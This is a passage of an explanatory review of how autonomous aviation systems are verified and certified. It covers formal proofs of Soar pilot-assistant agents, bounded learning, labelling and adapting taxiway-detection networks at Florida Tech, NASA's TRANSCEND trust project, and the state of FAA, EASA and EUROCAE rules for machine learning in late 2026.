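The throttle error shows what exhaustive checking can find. The rules covered values below and above 0.9 but omitted 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. Tests at 0.89 and 0.91 could both have passed. A careful tester would also have tried 0.9, but the checker covers that value without anyone having to think of it.

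### What the proofs depend on

The weakest part of the verification is the connection between the two sets of proofs. The team designed the agent and the AGREE model in parallel, and the two designs came to differ. For example, the model refers to a recommended sensor, but nothing in the agent corresponds to it. Referring to a variable's previous value is also easy in AGREE but awkward in nuXmv. The engineers therefore checked the closest equivalent they could write, which was that the agent does not switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

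nuXmv proved that property. But the contract also requires the replacement sensor to be reliable, and the agent never checked this. The engineers noticed only when they compared the contract with the agent. The agent had passed its proof while breaking the contract that the team-level proofs relied on. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose building future agents directly from the architectural model and keeping the two in step.

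Soar caused another problem because its variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer them. One wrong declaration, for the air brake, made every property that should have failed pass. For example, if a model treats the throttle as a whole number, the throttle can never equal 0.95, so any claim about what happens at 0.95 is true by default. The team began to suspect type errors because some proofs finished immediately. A simple safeguard is to run the checker on a property known to be false and confirm that it fails.

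The proofs also rely on a simplified description of the aircraft that the engineers took from the flight simulator. Among other things, this description links throttle to altitude and sets the thresholds for sensor errors. Without it, the checker produced the run described earlier, in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and another in which a faulty sensor recovered before the agent had diagnosed it. The first is physically absurd, but the second could easily happen when an aircraft flies between tall buildings and its GPS signal comes and goes. Excluding such runs makes the proofs easier, but it also means they cover fewer situations.

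Timing is another gap. In the simulator, the agent sometimes repeated a command because the first one had not yet taken effect, so the engineers made it keep track of the commands it had sent. The original proofs also assumed that the pilot would answer every warning on time. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later used a fault-analysis tool to study what happens when the pilot responds late.

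### Verifying what an agent learns

All of this is harder if the agent's rules can change. The poster describes one way to avoid this problem, which is to let the agent learn before it flies. Its designers represented a checklist as a graph, and the agent used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to find the best path through it. The agent then turned that path into new Soar rules. Engineers would verify the rules formally before giving them to the agent used in operation. They would prove, for example, that the agent starts the checklist by a certain step, checks every item and finishes within a set range of steps.

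The rules are then frozen in service, so the agent cannot learn in flight. Translation was also difficult because Soar fills in some values only while running.

The AHMIIAS team later tried a more limited kind of learning. Davis reports that they extended the air-taxi agent to learn how early a particular pilot wanted to hear about a potentially unreliable sensor. They then proved every requirement again for the new agent.

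An invented example shows why this kind of learning is relatively easy to verify. Suppose the agent warns the pilot when the GPS position differs from the others by more than T metres, and it can learn any T from 20 to 50. The safety requirement is that it always warns the pilot if the difference exceeds 60 metres. Because T is never more than 50, the requirement holds regardless of the pilot or what the agent has learned. If T had no upper limit, a pilot who kept dismissing warnings might teach the agent to wait until 100 metres, and the proof would fail.

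The limit on T keeps this agent safe. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly proposed limiting the values that an adaptive controller could learn. The limit works because T is a single number with a clear meaning. Engineers could also limit each weight in a neural network, but individual weights have no such meaning, so it would be hard to work out how those limits would affect the warning.

Chunking falls somewhere between the two. Engineers can read each new rule, but the rule may change which operator the agent selects in any situation that matches its conditions, so they need to check the whole set again. For this reason, Tate and colleagues expect most systems that keep learning to need continuous certification. The 21-second check on the drone's learned rules could easily run between flights, but in the air it would use up about a third of the one-minute timer.

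## Machine-learned components: the Florida Tech projects and current aviation rules

Unlike a Soar agent, a neural network that finds the painted line on a taxiway has no rules for an engineer to read, so evidence about it has to come mostly from images. According to Florida Tech's *NASA Grant Funds Research Exploring Methods of Training Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Bhattacharyya and his doctoral students Mohammed Abdul Hafeez Khan and Parth Ganeriwala collect their images with GoPro cameras at two Florida airports, and one December morning they took off at sunrise to capture the glare.

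From July 2024 to July 2025, NASA's Langley Research Center funded a project on data labelling and assurance for aircraft vision. Training a vision network can take more than 100,000 images, and people usually label each one by hand. The team wanted software to do most of the labelling. It also explored reducing the number of images needed, either by reusing a network already trained on roads or by training one on only four or five examples.

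### Labelling the images

The project built on a labelling program that Khan, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *ALINA*, had already described. ALINA uses conventional image processing to prepare training data for networks:

1. A person draws a trapezoid around the taxiway line in the first frame of a video. The program reuses it for every later frame.
2. The program converts the trapezoid to a bird's-eye view and keeps only pixels that are bright and strongly coloured, as yellow paint is.
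3. It counts those pixels in each column. If no column has at least 150, it records that the frame contains no line.
4. Otherwise it starts at the fullest column, gathers the neighbouring pixels that belong to the line, and marks them on the original frame.

ALINA labelled 60,249 frames at about 20 a second. To check the labels, the team outlined the lines by hand in 120 frames. ALINA found 98.45 per cent of the line pixels in those frames, while the group's earlier method found 91.14 per cent.

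That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts only missed pixels as errors, so a program that marked the entire trapezoid would score 100 per cent. The frames also come from three videos lasting less than 17 minutes in total. The team picked the 120 frames where the scene changed and cited the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem to argue that they represent the rest. The usual forms of those theorems assume independent random samples, and the team did not choose these frames that way.

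Runway markings, which are white, proved harder for ALINA to label. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) found that it still mislabelled features such as the horizon after they adjusted its colour settings. They proposed using a small neural network, AssistNet, to sort runway images from taxiway images first. ALINA would then label the taxiways, and a program they have yet to write would label the runways.

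AssistNet's first version, trained on a few hundred images, confused similar-looking surfaces. The team added more varied images, cropped them to the markings and reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on its validation set. But the team had used validation results to guide each round of changes, so the figure may overstate how well AssistNet would do at an unfamiliar airport. Faded and partly hidden taxiway markings still caused errors.

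### A road detector on a taxiway

In *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) tested lane detectors on taxiway images, scoring them from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false lines. A detector trained on roads scored close to zero. It had learned to detect lines on the left and right of the image, whereas a taxiway line usually runs up the middle.

Retraining improved the network's performance on taxiways but worsened it on the original roads. When the team adjusted fewer than 2,000 of the network's parameters, its taxiway score rose only to 21.2, and its score on the original roads fell to 19.2. After the same adjustment for a second set of road images, the network still scored 78.6 on the original roads. Retraining the whole final stage, about 430,000 parameters, raised the taxiway score to 76.9.

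The team solved this by leaving the original network unchanged and training a separate copy of its later stages for each new set of images. A second network compares each incoming image with the three known sets and sends it to the matching branch. The combined system achieved nearly the best scores the team could reach, and it stores far fewer numbers than three complete networks would.

The design may help with certification, because test results for the original branch remain valid when engineers add another. Its weak point is the selector, which always picks the closest of the three known sets, even when an image fits none of them. A snow-covered taxiway at night would still go to one of the branches. Engineers could have the system warn someone when an image differs too much from all three sets. Bhattacharyya has a similar goal, and told Florida Tech that learning where performance degrades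 will help his team build monitors that alert human operators.

### Trust between engineers and operators

Part of the problem TRANSCEND addresses is that a warning helps only if the person who receives it believes it. Bhattacharyya leads the project's engineering side, and Meredith Carroll, a professor of aviation human factors at Florida Tech, leads the human side. The project runs from August 2025 to 2028 under NASA's University Leadership Initiative. According to FLYING's *NASA Picks 3 Universities to Lead Autonomous Flight Research*, the three teams in that round could share up to $20 million. TRANSCEND's partners include Stanford, Penn State, Collins Aerospace and ResilienX, a company in Syracuse, New York.

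Bhattacharyya and Carroll start from a difference in what engineers and operators mean by trust, according to Florida Tech's *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*. Engineers call a system trustworthy if it performs as designed, while operators, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, trust a system that does what they expect.

Suppose engineers design a taxiway detector for daylight and test it thoroughly in those conditions. If it loses the line at dusk, it still meets its design, but a pilot who has relied on it all afternoon will see a failure, because nobody passed on the daylight assumption. Bhattacharyya asks, "How do we convey assumptions for trust, from design time to operation". He wants operators to know when a system will fail, especially if it has learned its behaviour.

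Florida Tech's *Transcend* lists three aims:

- **Trustworthy.** The system's outputs are accurate, robust and reliable.
- **Believed.** Operators give those outputs an appropriate degree of belief.
- **Relied upon.** The outputs are useful, timely and something an operator can act on.

A system can achieve any one of these without the others. The daylight detector was relied on at dusk, when it was no longer trustworthy. An accurate warning is useless if it arrives after the aircraft has left the taxiway, even if it is believed.

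These safety systems would monitor, assess and reduce risks across a network of air taxis and drones, and some would handle abnormal events in flight. They are harder to assure than the runtime assurance designs described earlier, where a simple, trusted monitor guards a learned component. If the monitor is also machine-learned, engineers need some other reason to trust it.

Florida Tech's *TRANSCEND Technical Challenge Areas* divides the work into four parts. The first is a theory of what trustworthiness means to both engineers and operators, with ways to measure it. The second is a set of design methods and tools, which draw on formal methods, explainable AI and simulator studies with people. In the third, the team and its industry partners will integrate these methods and test them in simulation. The fourth is a safety case, which they plan to turn into a toolkit so that other developers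 can assemble the argument and evidence for their own systems. Bhattacharyya and Carroll hope it will lay the groundwork for a future certification process.

All four are still goals. Florida Tech reports that students presented posters at the project's first annual review in June 2026 and that the team trained eight college teachers in AI, but it lists no experimental findings. The vision papers are the closest to results, but they address only the first aim, and none includes a test of whether a pilot would believe or use the output.

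### The rules in late 2026

A toolkit of this kind would have to fit regulations that are themselves unfinished. The main documents are plans, proposals or drafts:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Version I, released August 2024 | Separates frozen models from systems that learn in service |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI |
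| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published June 2026; comments closed in August | Guidance, newly extended to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of systems that use machine learning |

The FAA's position is clearest for frozen models. Under its roadmap, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, developers must consider every operating condition that the model will meet during its life. They can retrain it on the ground with data from service, but they must assure each new version, which limits how often they can release one. The aircraft would therefore improve in steps, with new evidence each time, instead of adapting in service. The FAA warns that adapting in service can degrade performance. FAA slides (2024) list using as much existing regulation as possible among the agency's guiding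 principles.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people, from those that only process information to those that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" used to develop it. It also warned that operators may trust outputs too much or too little, which is also a concern in TRANSCEND. EASA expects monitoring after deployment for declining performance and changes in the data, but its summary contains no rule on whether a system may change itself in service.

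When EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment, it described two additions relevant to Bhattacharyya's work, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. Symbolic AI includes rule-based agents like those written in Soar, and his team used reinforcement learning to teach an agent a checklist before flight. Covering reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because developers can train a system that way on the ground and then freeze it. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each domain.

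The joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has taken longest. They formed their committee in 2019. EUROCAE gave a publication date of December 2025, but SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December. The standard's title has also narrowed, from a process standard for products "implementing AI" to considerations for systems that use machine learning. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

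The most explicit limit on learning in flight comes from AVSI's industry report *AFE 87* (2020). Engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations concluded in the report that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be confined to systems that stop learning before they enter service.

### The case for certifying frozen models

Some researchers think frozen models need no new rules, at least where failure would do little harm. Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to meet every applicable objective of the existing standards at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives.

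If a taxiway detector's failure would be a minor nuisance, its designers can write an ordinary requirement, for example that it shall place the line within half a metre in 95 per cent of a specified set of images. They train the network before software development begins and give it to the programmers as a finished design. The network then counts as the low-level requirements, which need not be traced or verified at Level D. Testers check the finished program against the written requirement, and structural coverage does not apply.

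The argument is sound, but it depends on the fact that Level D does not require developers to show how the software reaches its answers. At Level C and above, they would have to trace and verify the network itself, which Dmitriev and colleagues leave for future work. They also exclude systems that learn in operation. The proposal therefore offers a route to certification for minor functions and a way to gain experience, much as Jacklin suggested for adaptive controllers that act only when a pilot turns them on.

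Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tried a related process, also limited to frozen models at Level D, on a network that identifies vehicles from the air. In their tests, noise and changed surroundings made the network less accurate, and later monitoring found vehicles and conditions missing from its training data. They combine all their checks into one weighted score out of 100. A weakness is that good paperwork can make up for poor robustness, whereas DO-178C expects a developer to meet each objective separately.

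Aerospace America reports that a conference panel dismissed several claims about AI as myths, including that all AI is non-deterministic, that AI systems are not safe, and that certifying them would need a whole new set of assurance methods. The panel included Darren Cofer, a co-author of the 2015 report, and Natasha Neogi, who has worked with Bhattacharyya on Soar agents and taxiway images.

The panel was right about determinism, because a frozen network performs the same arithmetic on the same image and so can give the same answer every time. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but that is true of only some of them. A camera on a moving aircraft almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so engineers need more than determinism. They also need to know that similar pictures will produce similar answers.

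The claim about safety is harder to judge. Kim Wasson of the air-taxi company Joby said a system counts as safe if its developers can demonstrate the right processes, but the industry is still deciding what those processes should be for learned components. Cofer himself said unintended behaviour is the main way AI systems are unsafe and called for larger sets of validation data.

### What remains hard

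The Florida Tech work illustrates the three main challenges that Cofer listed in the summary of a 2023 talk: checking the quality of datasets, defining the situations in which a system will operate, and showing that a model has no unintended behaviour.

AssistTaxi, the group's taxiway and runway dataset, has more than 300,000 frames, but the lane-detection experiments had only 5,500 labelled images. If a program labels the rest, its mistakes could enter both the training and test data, and a network that copied those mistakes would then pass its tests. The images also come from only two airports, so good results on them are weak evidence that a network can handle snow or unfamiliar markings.

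The near-zero score on taxiways shows how badly a network can perform outside its training conditions. Engineers can respond by specifying the conditions in which it may operate. Daylight is easy to specify, but glare, wet paint and worn markings vary continuously, so someone has to decide how much of each is acceptable.

Unintended behaviour is the hardest to rule out. In the low-altitude alarm described at the start, a coverage tool could find the forgotten line of code that muted the warning. But a network might learn to follow the edge of the grass instead of the paint, and no line of code would reveal this. Engineers would have to find an image in which the grass edge and the paint lead in different directions.

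Testing on more images lowers the error rate that can be ruled out, but slowly. If a network makes no mistakes on 2,000 independent test images, that shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 in 670. At 20 images a second, that rate would allow an error roughly every half-minute. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million independent images without an error, and neighbouring frames of a video are not independent. A system can smooth over an isolated bad frame, but glare that hides the line in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

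### Who cites the 2015 report

It is difficult to show how much the 2015 report contributed to any of these rules. Its clearest documented use is in a review for the car industry, where Borg and colleagues used the report's four certification challenges, described earlier.

There is little evidence of the 2015 report's influence beyond that review. Dmitriev and colleagues cite Borg and colleagues as an example of research on verification, but the 2015 report is not among their 32 references. EASA's September paper states, without citing a source, that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully through requirements. This is close to the report's central point, but Wilkinson and colleagues had also traced the difficulty to requirements in 2013, so the resemblance does not show where EASA got the idea.

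Cofer sits on the SAE committee that is writing the new standard. His membership is not evidence that the committee used the report, because he also helped to write DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, and has led many other research programmes.
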